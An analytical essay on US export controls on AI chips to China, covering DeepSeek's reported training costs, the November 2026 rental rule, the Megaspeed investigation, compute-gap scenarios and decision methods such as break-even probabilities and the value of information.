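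Outsiders could check the chip-hours DeepSeek reported for training V3, and they hold up. Epoch AI estimates that the training took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Spread over 2.788 million chip-hours, that is about 340 trillion operations a second for each chip, or roughly a third of an H800's top speed with 16-bit numbers. This is about what a well-run training job achieves, so DeepSeek's figure was probably honest, despite accusations that it was a lie.

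DeepSeek's figure for the cost of training V3 was accurate but easily misread. Many people compared it with the billions that American companies were spending, but those billions paid for chips, buildings, staff, failed experiments and serving millions of users. The fair comparison was with one American training run. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in January 2025 that his company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He had a commercial interest in playing DeepSeek down, but if he was right, DeepSeek had cut the cost several-fold, not several hundred-fold. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek and its parent company had about $1.6 billion worth of servers. DeepSeek published another accurate but easily misread figure in September 2025, when it reported in *Nature* that the additional training that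 turned V3 into R1 had cost about $294,000.

Cheaper training does not seem to reduce the need for Nvidia's chips, although investors inferred that it would, because a company can train a bigger model instead. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, and Chinese developers went on buying, renting and smuggling all the chips they could get.

DeepSeek's report gave little reason to conclude, as some people in Washington did from R1, that export controls had failed. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on Nvidia's H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the first controls, and sold it to China lawfully until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese buyers got about 116,000 of them. V3 was therefore evidence that the first controls had a gap, which the American government already knew,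 and offered little evidence about whether the tightened controls worked.

According to Interconnects, DeepSeek pivoted to reasoning models extremely quickly and released one before many American companies did. Anyone who had assumed that China was years behind had good reason to reconsider. But DeepSeek did not stay level with the leaders, if CAISI's estimate that V4 was eight months behind them is right.

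An analyst could have avoided most of these mistakes in January 2025, without secret information, by checking which model the figure was for and what it covered. The report had been public for a month and included a plain-English warning about what the figure left out.

Fifteen months later, analysts could have made the same kind of mistake about DeepSeek's V4. The company said it had optimised the model for Huawei's chips, and Reuters reported that it had used them for some of the training. If DeepSeek had done most of the training on Huawei's chips, that would be important evidence that China could manage without Nvidia. But Cunningham points out in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that "training" covers several stages, and that the first costs far more than the later ones. Huawei did not say in its statement which stage its chips had handled.

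## Whether a measure would slow the programme

Suppose a minister learns that Chinese models are six months behind and that the next one may help attackers break into power grids. This is a reason to look for a measure, but it does not show that any particular measure would slow the Chinese programme. To judge that, an analyst has to estimate the measure's *counterfactual effect*, the difference between what happens with the measure and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so the estimate always depends partly on an assumption.

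Nvidia's sales show how much the assumption matters. Its revenue from customers in China and Hong Kong rose from $5.8 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023, a few months after the first chip controls, to $17.1 billion two years later. The controls may still have cut China's purchases, because Nvidia's worldwide revenue grew almost fivefold over the same period, from $27 billion to $130.5 billion, and China's share fell from 21 to 13 per cent. If China had kept its share, it would have spent about $28 billion in the later year, about $11 billion more than it did. This comparison is better than looking at the change in China's purchases alone, but it assumes that Chinese demand would have grown as fast as demand elsewhere. It also relies on billing addresses, so it leaves out smuggled chips.

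### From a rule to a delay

A chip rule delays a harm only if the government enforces it, the rival ends up with less compute, its models improve more slowly, and that slower improvement postpones the harm. The effect usually shrinks along the way.

Take the November rule on large rentals, and ChinaTalk's middle estimate that Chinese firms rent about 1.03 million of their 2.8 million H100-equivalents. Suppose the rule ends 60 per cent of the rentals, and Chinese firms replace a third of what they lose with smuggled chips or Huawei's:

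compute lost = 1.03 million × 0.6 × 2/3 ≈ 410,000

That is about 15 per cent of China's compute. A minister who knew only that China rents more than a third of its compute might have expected a loss more than twice as large. The 60 per cent and the third are invented for the example, and an analyst would need evidence for both. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not estimate either figure, or the delay it expected, in its press release on the rule.

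### Four years of chip controls

| Date | What Washington did | Main reason it gave | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Required licences to sell China the best AI chips and the tools to make them | Possible use in weapons, military planning and surveillance | Nvidia designed chips just inside the limits |
| October 2023 | Tightened the limits and covered more countries | The redesigned chips could still train advanced models | Nvidia designed the much weaker H20 |
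| December 2024 | Restricted fast memory and more chipmaking tools, and blacklisted 140 companies | China's effort to make advanced chips for military use | China banned exports of gallium and germanium to the United States |
| January 2025 | Issued the worldwide AI Diffusion Rule, and made chip plants check customers more carefully | Diversion through third countries and front companies | Washington never enforced the worldwide scheme |
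| April to August 2025 | Stopped sales of the H20, then allowed them again | First the risk of use in Chinese supercomputers, then commercial and diplomatic gains | Beijing discouraged companies from buying the chip |
| January 2026 | Began case-by-case review of licences for chips up to about the level of the H200 | Benefits to American companies and jobs | China gained a legal route to better chips than it could make |
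| November 2026 | Restricted large rentals abroad and required licences for five more countries | Chinese firms were getting round the ban on sales | Too early to tell |

The 2022 limits show how a company can reduce a rule's effect without breaking it. They covered a chip only if it was both very powerful and able to exchange data very quickly with other chips. Nvidia went on selling to China by making chips with slower links, including the H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security dropped the link-speed test a year later, but by then Chinese companies had bought the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3.

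Most of the reasons in the table concern what China might do with the chips, so they are evidence of a threat. There was much less public evidence of how far each step would set China back. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticises the controls, traces their rationale to an autumn 2022 speech by Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser. Sullivan said the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in certain technologies. An analyst can't test whether a policy meets that aim, because it doesn't set a point at which the lead is large enough.

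The aim of the controls has also been unclear at times. In *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), Rhodium Group had to infer the purpose of the bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the AI Diffusion Rule, and thought one aim was to concentrate the training of large frontier models in the United States and trusted partner countries. Triolo argues in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that controls meant for a few technologies critical to national security gradually spread to much of the chip industry. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* gives the most usable account, in which the controls are aimed at AI and the computing power it needs, not at chips for their own sake. If so, analysts should judge the controls by China's compute and models, and treat Nvidia's sales and Huawei's phones as minor evidence.

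The reversals of 2025 and 2026 depended on a different theory of what would hold China back. Supporters of selling the H20 hoped to keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. According to Phenomenal World (2025), security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration told the commerce secretary that allowing the sales was "a strategic misstep". The decision to sell the H200 mattered more because the chip is far more powerful than the H20. The Bureau of Industry and Security attached conditions to the new licences, including a cap on each chip's sales to China at half its sales to American customers. The cap slows China compared with unlimited sales, but it gives China more compute than the ban it replaced.

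### What the November rule covers

The full text of the rental rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), leaves a good deal open. A data centre needs a licence for controlled chips if it provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in certain other countries. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million units of *total processing performance*, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For an H100 working with 16-bit numbers:

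990 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units, and 12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

A data centre can rent Chinese companies the equivalent of about 760 H100s without a licence. The Shanghai start-up in Indonesia used about three times as many chips. Sites that work together count as one site, but a company could still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. It couldn't easily train one large model on them, though it could serve users or run many small experiments. The rule should therefore hamper large training runs more than other uses.

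The bureau will consider applications above the threshold case by case, so the rule is not a ban. If the bureau grants most licences, China will lose little. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that picks the next video or product for a user. But the same chips can run a recommender and train a language model on the same day, and cloud companies generally don't check what their customers are running.

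Exporters can still send chips to the five extra countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil) without the new licence if they report the shipments and the receiving company has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. Ownership checks therefore matter a great deal. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* found that at least two of Nvidia's customers in California have Chinese owners. A company's address is therefore poor evidence of who will use its chips, although the finding does not prove that either company broke a rule.

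Data centres that were already renting large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Any effect measured before then will mostly reflect how companies prepared for the rule, including the rush to reserve chips in the days before it came out.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean company, buys Nvidia chips and rents them to Chinese customers. It is the best-known test of whether Washington can enforce its export controls, and much of the public information about it comes from unnamed officials.

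The Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department gave their own account in a joint statement on 17 November. Commerce began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive. Justice then took the lead in a criminal investigation. 黃 (2026) points out in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* that the departments announced no charges and did not say how many chips were involved.

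On 23 November, Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, and will now presume against granting them licences. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the reason, a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved in the diversion" of advanced chips, and notes that the listing is not a finding that diversion took place. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). Hours before the listing, Nvidia's board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, less than two weeks after he resigned over a relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

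| Claim | Who makes it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed is under criminal investigation | The two departments | Whether prosecutors will charge anyone |
| There is a significant risk of diversion | The Commerce Department | Whether any diversion took place |
| Megaspeed imported $787 million of Nvidia chips after Nvidia cut it off | Bloomberg | Who supplied them, and where they are now |
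| Megaspeed smuggled chips into China | Press reports | How many, if any |
| Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's general counsel contacted investigators | Press reports | Why; Commerce officials deny that senior colleagues interfered |
| A Megaspeed executive worked for Chinese intelligence | Unnamed American officials | Whether it is true; Beijing denies it |

The dispute about the pause is hard to settle from the public record. 吳 (2026), in *美商務部、司法部罕見聯合公布「Megaspeed」調查進度 駁不準確報導*, reads the joint statement as showing that the investigation never stopped, which goes further than what the departments wrote. They wrote that Justice took over after the June inspection, but they gave no date and did not mention Nvidia's lawyer, so their account fits either a pause or an ordinary handover.

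An analyst shouldn't dismiss anonymous reports altogether. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* relied on two unnamed people, and the rule later appeared. But the article could have misled readers about who was behind the rule, because the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's press release.

The Megaspeed case is good evidence that enforcement is slow, since Commerce took about two years to blacklist the company after opening an inquiry. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays a Bloomberg figure that suggests a determined buyer can find another seller when a manufacturer refuses to sell. The case is much weaker evidence of how many chips reach China illegally. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*,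 reports that Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, but such rentals could be lawful before the November rule, whatever their size.

The blacklisting may also have limited reach, because for now it does not automatically cover Megaspeed subsidiaries that the Bureau of Industry and Security hasn't named. In 2025 the bureau extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, then suspended that change as part of a truce with China. The bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027.

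### What the controls have achieved so far

Some of the best evidence that the controls reduced China's compute comes from Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on advanced chips was. In December 2025 DeepSeek wrote in a technical paper that its V3.2 model knew less about the world than the leading American models because it was trained with less compute. The next month Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that his team used most of its compute to meet customers' demands, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research.

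These admissions of a chip shortage deserve some weight because they don't fit well with Beijing's message that the controls have failed, and because DeepSeek gave a technical explanation that other researchers could assess. But a shortage is also a convenient excuse for being behind. Tencent, by contrast, told investors in 2025 that it had stockpiled enough chips to train several more generations of models. The controls evidently hurt companies with stockpiles less than those without, though that protection will shrink as the stockpiles run down.

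There is also plenty of evidence of leaks. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Nvidia is barred from selling to China, in Chinese models. Developers could have smuggled the chips or lawfully rented them abroad, and the traces don't show which. Yang's *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (2026) reports that even blacklisted universities have obtained Nvidia's products. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If that is right, even perfect enforcement against both would leave China with more than half of the compute it has now.

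The Justice and Commerce departments cite 17 people charged in six investigations involving billions of dollars' worth of chips. These figures are hard to interpret, because more prosecutions could mean that agents are catching a larger share of smugglers or that there are more smugglers. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the chip rules in 2024, but it focused on how Commerce had implemented them and helped companies comply. Such an audit is useful for judging enforcement, but it doesn't show whether the rules achieve much, even if Commerce administers them well.

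The controls have cost American companies money. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge when the government stopped H20 sales in April 2025. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that American suppliers of Chinese companies targeted by earlier export controls lost a total of about $130 billion in market value. Neither figure is evidence that China lost as much. Nvidia loses the same amount whether Huawei makes the sale instead or nobody does, but China ends up with fewer chips only if nobody does.

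Overall, the controls have very likely reduced China's compute. No one has published a good estimate of how much better China's models would be without them.

### Do controls speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Critics expect the controls to backfire. They argue that a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, that Huawei will spend the money on better chips, and that China will end up with an industry Washington cannot influence. Three years after the first controls, The Cipher Brief judged that they had gained time but also promoted a separate Chinese industry. An opinion piece at RealClearWire (2025) quotes the market research firm Yole Group, which links the trade war to China's push for an independent chip industry. The piece puts China's share of global contract chipmaking capacity at 21 per cent, and Yole expects it to reach 30 per cent by 2030.

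Much of the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. A share of all chipmaking capacity includes the older kinds of chips used in cars and washing machines, so it is weak evidence about AI. Wilse-Samson's *High Technology Competition* describes the surprise in August 2023 when Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made on older equipment. But analysts had already found a simpler SMIC chip of the same generation in July 2022, before the first AI chip controls. Huawei's output of AI chips is also misleading as evidence of self-reliance. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made about two million of the processor dies for those chips on behalf of a customer that seems to have been a front, which is evidence of successful evasion.

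Defenders of the controls answer that China wanted its own chip industry anyway. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* makes this argument, and Contrary Research supplies good evidence for it. In 2014, eight years before the controls, Beijing published a plan to lead the world in chips by 2030 and seeded a fund with $26.1 billion. Defenders also point to the gap in quality. The Hudson Institute estimates that Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, perhaps rising to 17 times by 2027, and gives the controls much of the credit. The comparison is useful, but it doesn't show how large the gap would have been without the controls.

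Both sides could be right about chips while only one is right about AI. Suppose that without controls China would buy 2 million H100-equivalents a year from Nvidia and make 500,000. With controls, it smuggles in 400,000 and makes 800,000:

without controls: 2,000,000 + 500,000 = 2.5 million
with controls: 400,000 + 800,000 = 1.2 million

In this example, the controls raise Chinese production by 60 per cent but still halve the country's new compute. Chinese factories would have to make 2.1 million, more than four times what they would have made without the controls, to cancel that reduction.

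To settle the argument, analysts would need to know whether Chinese chipmakers lack customers or lack the means to make more chips. If Huawei sells every chip it can produce, the extra demand created by controls can do little to raise its output in the short run, and each H200 that Nvidia sells to China adds to the country's total supply. If Huawei has unsold chips, American competition would hurt it, and the critics have a stronger case. Useful data would include Huawei's order backlog, the share of SMIC's advanced chips that work, and China's output of fast memory. Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking tools also need separate assessments, because a ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei more customers, while a ban on tools makes it harder for Huawei's suppliers to make its chips.

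Comparing orders for Chinese chips before, during and after the 2025 interruption in H20 sales would not isolate its effect, because Beijing discouraged companies from buying H20s once they were available again. That is some evidence for the defenders, since it shows Beijing pressing for self-reliance even when Washington was willing to sell. The defenders seem to have the better argument for the next few years, because China's main difficulty is making enough advanced chips. The critics may be right about the 2030s, when the extra money and experience could have had time to produce results.

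### Rhodium's scenarios

In its December paper, *Recursive Self-Denial*, Rhodium Group estimated how the compute gap would develop under two American policies. The gap here means the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms. Under the *transactional* policy, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud companies. Under *strict enforcement*, Washington stops smuggling and unregulated rentals and withdraws the licences for H200 sales. Rhodium then considered a weak and a strong expansion of China's own chip production:

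| Gap in 2030 | Weak Chinese chip production | Strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

To isolate the effect of strict enforcement, an analyst has to hold China's production constant. Strict enforcement widens the gap from 5 to 17 if production is weak, and from 3 to 5 if it is strong. Comparing 17 with 3 would wrongly suggest that enforcement alone makes the gap nearly six times as large, because those two figures also assume different levels of production.

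The ratios make more sense as amounts of compute. If the United States has 100 units in every case, China has:

| China's compute in 2030 (United States = 100) | Weak production | Strong production |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional policy | 20 | 33 |
| Strict enforcement | 6 | 20 |
| Reduction from strict enforcement | 14 | 13 |

Strict enforcement removes about the same amount of compute whether Chinese chip production is weak or strong, presumably because it cuts off the same American chips. That amount is 70 per cent of China's compute if production is weak and 40 per cent if it is strong. An analyst who predicts a 17-fold lead is therefore forecasting Chinese chip production as much as American policy.

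Those factories are hard to observe from outside. Published production targets and early estimates of Huawei's output have both been unreliable, and SMIC does not publish how many of its advanced chips work. Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei will still be far behind Nvidia in 2028, mainly because it lacks enough fast memory, supports the weak case. But the forecast covers only one company and a date two years earlier, and it could prove wrong if China solved its memory problem.

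If the critics are entirely right about self-reliance, strict enforcement will lead to strong Chinese production and a transactional policy will leave production weak. In the first table, the gap in 2030 is then five times under both policies. On Rhodium's figures, a backlash of this size can therefore cancel the benefit of strict enforcement by that date but not reverse it. Strict enforcement may still be worthwhile for a minister who is mainly worried about the next year or two, because Rhodium puts the gap in 2027 at 12 times under strict enforcement and 7 times under the transactional policy.

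The figure of 17 times doesn't estimate the effect of the November rental rule, because Rhodium's strict-enforcement scenario includes action against smuggling and an end to H200 licences, which the rule does not. The rule could even serve the transactional policy if the bureau used its licences to steer Chinese customers to American cloud companies. Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two policies.

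### From fewer chips to weaker models

Developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less compute, which is what people usually mean by *algorithmic progress*. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If that were the whole story, a country with half its rival's compute would be eight months behind, and one with a quarter would be 16 months behind:

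lag in months = 8 × log₂(compute gap)

For a sixfold gap, about what Rhodium Group sees today, the formula gives a lag of 21 months. In the 2026 measurements, the actual lag on broad tests was roughly four to eight months. In August, Rhodium rated the United States and its allies as dominant in chips and cloud computing, but at parity in AI models.

Compute evidently matters less to the lag than the formula implies. Chinese developers can read American research and distil American models, so they do not have to make every discovery themselves. American companies also use many of their chips to serve customers. Familiar tests may also understate the lag, as CAISI's private tests suggest.

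The formula can still give a rough idea of a measure's possible effect. It gives a delay of just under two months for the loss of 15 per cent of China's compute in the rental example. But the formula puts the lag at 21 months, when the true lag is about six. If it overstates the delay in the same proportion, the true delay is about two weeks. For Rhodium's scenarios, the same correction gives a delay of about four months for the move from 5 times to 17, and less than two months for the move from 3 times to 5. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts, and faster algorithmic progress would shrink them further.

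There are two good arguments that chips still matter. First, American developers can adopt the efficient methods that Chinese companies publish and run them on many more chips, so a new method does not necessarily close the gap. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT found that much of the past gain in efficiency came from methods that help most at large scale, which favours whoever has more compute. Second, the correction assumes that Chinese developers can go on copying. If American companies stopped most distillation, the same shortage of chips would probably delay China for longer.

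Compute could also become more important if AI systems take over AI research, because more chips would then mean more researchers. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies limit the share of their compute used to make models more capable. They estimate that a 15 per cent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. In their example, a company would otherwise use 64 per cent, so the cap cuts its research compute to about a quarter of that level. In Rhodium's figures, strict enforcement combined with weak Chinese production makes a similar cut, from 20 units to 6, but the corrected formula gives a delay of only four months.

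The figures differ partly because Larsen and Dean estimate a delay for the leaders, who have nobody to copy. Their figure also depends on a model of an event that has not happened, whereas the correction to the formula relies on what happened in 2026, before AI could do most of the research. An analyst should give the minister both figures and explain that the choice between them depends mainly on how soon AI research will be automated.

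### Whether the harm arrives later

Slowing a rival's AI programme delays some harms more than others. In the rental rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists better weapons, cyber-espionage, disinformation and the theft of algorithms among its concerns. Models that anyone can download already write convincing disinformation, so taking chips away now would do little to delay it. It would do more to delay cyber attacks. In July, Kimi K3 could not turn browser flaws into the most serious kind of attack, and every month before a Chinese model can do so gives software makers time to find and repair those flaws. The delay helps only if they use that time and attackers cannot get the same help from an American model through a false account.

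Chip controls may delay weapons less than any other harm, although weapons are the reason officials give most often for the controls. If China lost 15 per cent of its compute, Beijing could protect the army's share and cut the supply for chatbots and video apps instead. The average Chinese model might then improve more slowly while military projects continued at the same pace. To check for this, an analyst would need to know how China divides its chips between military and civilian users, which no public estimate of Chinese compute shows.

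## How much evidence a recommendation needs

Nobody can yet say how long the November rule will delay Chinese developers, or whether Beijing will protect the army's share of the chips. The minister still has to decide, because leaving the rental market open is also a decision. How good the evidence must be depends on how much harm a mistake in either direction would do, as the debate over inductive risk suggested. For a measure meant to slow a rival, a short calculation expresses the required strength of evidence as a number.

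### The break-even probability

Call the probability of the threat *p*, the harm it would do *L*, the share of that harm the measure would avert *r*, and the cost of the measure *C*. On average, the measure pays if

p × r × L > C

Dividing both sides by r × L gives the *break-even probability*, the probability of the threat above which the measure is worth its cost:

break-even probability = C / (r × L)

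Suppose the threat is a wave of Chinese cyber attacks that would do $400 billion of damage, and that a ban on chip rentals would avert a quarter of it at a cost of $10 billion. (These figures are invented.) Then

10 / (0.25 × 400) = 10%

A minister who puts the chance of the attacks at one in four should issue the ban, although American analysts would call that "unlikely". At one in twenty, the ban isn't worth issuing. The evidence only has to show that a threat's probability is above the break-even figure, even if the threat is unlikely.

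The harm and the cost have to be in the same unit, so the policy analyst and the minister must decide how many dollars Malaysia's goodwill is worth. The intelligence analyst can supply p and much of the evidence for r.

The result depends heavily on r:

| Share of the harm averted (r) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 25% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 50% | 5% |

If an analyst knows only that r for the ban lies between 5 and 50 per cent, the threat might have to be more likely than not to justify recommending the ban, or a one-in-twenty chance might be enough. Better intelligence about the threat will not narrow that range. Uncertainty about what a measure would do can therefore matter more than uncertainty about the threat, which usually gets more attention.

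The real rental rule's effect is about as uncertain as this. A loss of 15 per cent of China's compute might delay its developers by between two weeks and almost two months. Suppose software makers need another year to repair the flaws that a stronger Chinese model could exploit, and that the damage would fall evenly over that year. A two-week delay would then prevent about 4 per cent of the harm, and a delay of almost two months about 16 per cent. With the same cost and harm as before, the break-even probability is over 60 per cent for the short delay and about 16 per cent for the long one.

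Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* that a decision maker can learn little from a 20 per cent forecast about whether any particular action would change that figure. They want forecasters to answer conditional questions instead. For the rental rule, an analyst could ask forecasters how likely a serious Chinese cyber attack is by the end of 2028 if the rule stays, and how likely if Washington repeals it. The difference between the two answers is p × r, so nobody has to estimate p and r separately.

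### One number or a range

In the spring of 2011, American officials gave President Obama different estimates of the probability that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. The leader of the CIA team said 95 per cent, the agency's deputy director said 60, and others said anywhere from 30 to 80. Obama complained that the estimates gave him "not more certainty but more confusion", and concluded that the odds were about fifty-fifty.

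Friedman and Zeckhauser (2013), in *Handling and Mishandling Estimative Probability*, argue that for a choice the president has to make now, a range of probabilities always implies a single one. They imagine two urns, one with 40 winning marbles in every hundred and the other with 80. Someone who doesn't know which urn they are drawing from has a 60 per cent chance of winning. Acting as if the chance were lower gives the worse urn more weight than the evidence supports. If the higher figure is twice as credible as the lower, the chance is 67 per cent. Likewise, four equally credible estimates of 40, 60, 80 and 95 per cent average 69, well above Obama's fifty-fifty. The lowest figures probably deserved less weight, since they came from a team with orders to be sceptical.

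The same argument applies to the effect of a measure. If every value of r from 5 to 50 per cent is equally likely, the average is 27.5 per cent, and the break-even probability for the rental ban is 10 / (0.275 × 400), or about 9 per cent. Averaging the extreme break-even figures, 5 and 50 per cent, would give about three times the correct figure.

Many intelligence professionals resist this much precision. The CIA's review of *War and Chance*, a later book by Jeffrey Friedman, describes the demand for point estimates as more radical than nearly all advocates of numerical probabilities would accept. But Friedman and Zeckhauser do not want analysts to reduce everything to a point estimate. A range for the number of rented chips should remain a range, because the number is an outcome and not a probability. If an intelligence analyst has no basis for a figure, the policy analyst can report the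 break-even probability instead. The policy analyst can write "The ban is worthwhile only if the chance of these attacks is above about one in ten" without estimating that chance, and the minister can see that issuing the ban would imply a belief that the chance is higher than that.

A clearly stated probability can still be inaccurate. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) collected more than 60,000 judgements from 1,894 military and civilian officials from over forty NATO allies and partners. When they said that a statement had a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true 58 per cent of the time, and 96 per cent of them would have scored better by being less certain about everything. These were quick survey answers, and studies of finished intelligence work have found more mixed results. One study of 1,514 Canadian forecasts found too little confidence. Still,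 a minister can ask whether overconfidence as large as Friedman found would change the decision. It makes no difference whether the true probability is 90 or 58 per cent if the break-even probability is 10 per cent. But if the break-even probability is 50 per cent, an official's estimate of 60 per cent may not be enough to justify the recommendation.

The officials were especially prone to false positives, or believing things that are not so. That bias could inflate estimates of a measure's success as easily as estimates of a threat. *War and Chance* (Friedman, 2019) recounts how the Joint Chiefs of Staff told President Kennedy in 1961 that the plan to invade Cuba at the Bay of Pigs had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The officer who wrote this meant about three in ten and intended it as a warning, but Kennedy took it as an endorsement. After the invasion failed, he wondered why nobody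 had warned him. Analysts who recommend a chip rule should also put a figure on its chance of success. In Friedman's 2025 study, two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence, so analysts have little reason to skip it.

### Whether to wait for more evidence

The *value of information* is how much better a decision is expected to be if something is learned before it is taken. Suppose the chance of the cyber attacks is 30 per cent, and that the ban is equally likely to avert 5 per cent of the harm or 50 per cent. Issuing it now is worth, in billions of dollars,

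0.3 × 0.275 × 400 − 10 = 23

Suppose a study could reveal r before the minister decides. If r is 50 per cent, the ban is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × 400 − 10 = 50. If r is 5 per cent, it is worth 0.3 × 0.05 × 400 − 10 = −4, so the minister drops it and gets 0 instead. The average with the study is therefore 25, compared with 23 without it. A perfect study is worth the difference of 2, and a real study is worth less.

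The study is worth surprisingly little given how much uncertainty it removes, because it helps only if the ban is nearly useless, and even then it saves just 4. Delaying the ban can easily lose more than the study is worth. If the ban's costs and benefits would build up evenly over five years, a study that delays it by five months is not worth doing.

Information is more valuable when the decision is close. If the chance of attacks were only 9 per cent, issuing the ban now would be worth almost nothing, but the same study would be worth about 4. Information that cannot change the decision is worth nothing. With the threat at 30 per cent, a spy who could tell the minister whether the true figure was 20 or 40 would add nothing, because the ban is the better choice at both. Knowing for certain whether the attacks would come would be worth 7, but no agency can supply that certainty.

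Ministers need to hear both an estimate and how much it might change. Friedman and Zeckhauser call the second of these the estimate's *responsiveness*, and think it should replace vague statements of low or high confidence. They describe several situations in which the chance that bin Laden is in the compound is 70 per cent. In one, analysts have run out of sources, and in a month they will probably say 60, 70 or 80 per cent. In another, they have a 15 per cent chance of proving within the month that he is not there and a 35 per cent chance of proving that he is. A president who would order the raid at anything above 55 per cent has no reason to wait in the first situation, but in the second, waiting might prevent a raid on the wrong house.

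Two presidential decisions support this. In 2007 American analysts were almost certain that a building at al-Kibar, in Syria, was a reactor with a military purpose. They also thought it was years from producing material for a weapon, so they could keep studying it with little risk. President Bush decided not to attack, though Israel destroyed the building later that year. The evidence that Osama bin Laden was living in Abbottabad, Pakistan, was weaker. But by the spring of 2011 the agencies had tried every practical way of finding out who lived in the compound, and each week made it more likely that the residents would notice the surveillance or leave. President Obama ordered the raid. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) compares the two cases and concludes that what changed between Obama's first briefing and the raid was how much more he could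 expect to learn.

They also tested 223 officials at the National War College in Washington. Each read about proposed operations, such as a hostage rescue, and rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they favoured gathering more information before acting. When analysts said that more study could change their estimate, the average rating was above 5 whether or not the analysts agreed with one another. When more study was unlikely to change anything, the average was 4.3 if the analysts agreed and 5.0 if they disagreed. So the officials often wanted more information even when it was unlikely to help. Disagreement among experts makes a decision harder to defend in public, but the minister gains nothing by delaying if further study won't settle the disagreement.

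In the case of rented chips, new evidence would change some estimates more than others. The licence applications due by 17 February 2027 should give the Bureau of Industry and Security a much better count of rentals than it had in November. An analyst writing in December could therefore say that the estimate of rented compute may change a lot by March. The estimate of how Chinese chipmaking will respond over five years will barely change by then, so it is not a reason to wait.

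### Measures that a government can withdraw

A minister can also act first and study the effect while the measure runs. Suppose the rental ban's costs and benefits build up evenly over five years, and one year is enough to show whether it works. If r is 50 per cent, the government keeps the ban, for a net gain of 50. If r is 5 per cent, the government withdraws the ban after a year, with costs of 2 and benefits of 1.2, for a net loss of 0.8. The average is a net gain of 24.6, compared with 23 for a ban that nobody can withdraw and 20 for waiting a year to find out before acting. The break-even probability falls from about 9 per cent to about 6 per cent.

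A reversible measure needs less evidence only if withdrawing it ends the damage it does. Some of the damage from a chip rule may last, for example if the rule leads Beijing to spend permanently more on its own chip industry. If half of the $10 billion were lasting damage that began on the first day, the break-even probability would be nearly 8 per cent, and most of the advantage of reversibility would be gone. An irreversible measure cannot be tried out first, so the case for it has to be complete before it starts.

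The government also has to be willing to withdraw a measure that isn't working. Officials who wrote a rule seldom look hard for proof that it failed, and companies that profit from it will lobby to keep it. An expiry date helps because the measure lapses unless somebody makes the case for renewing it. The US government already faces one such date, 10 January 2027, when its suspension of controls on the subsidiaries of blacklisted Chinese companies runs out.

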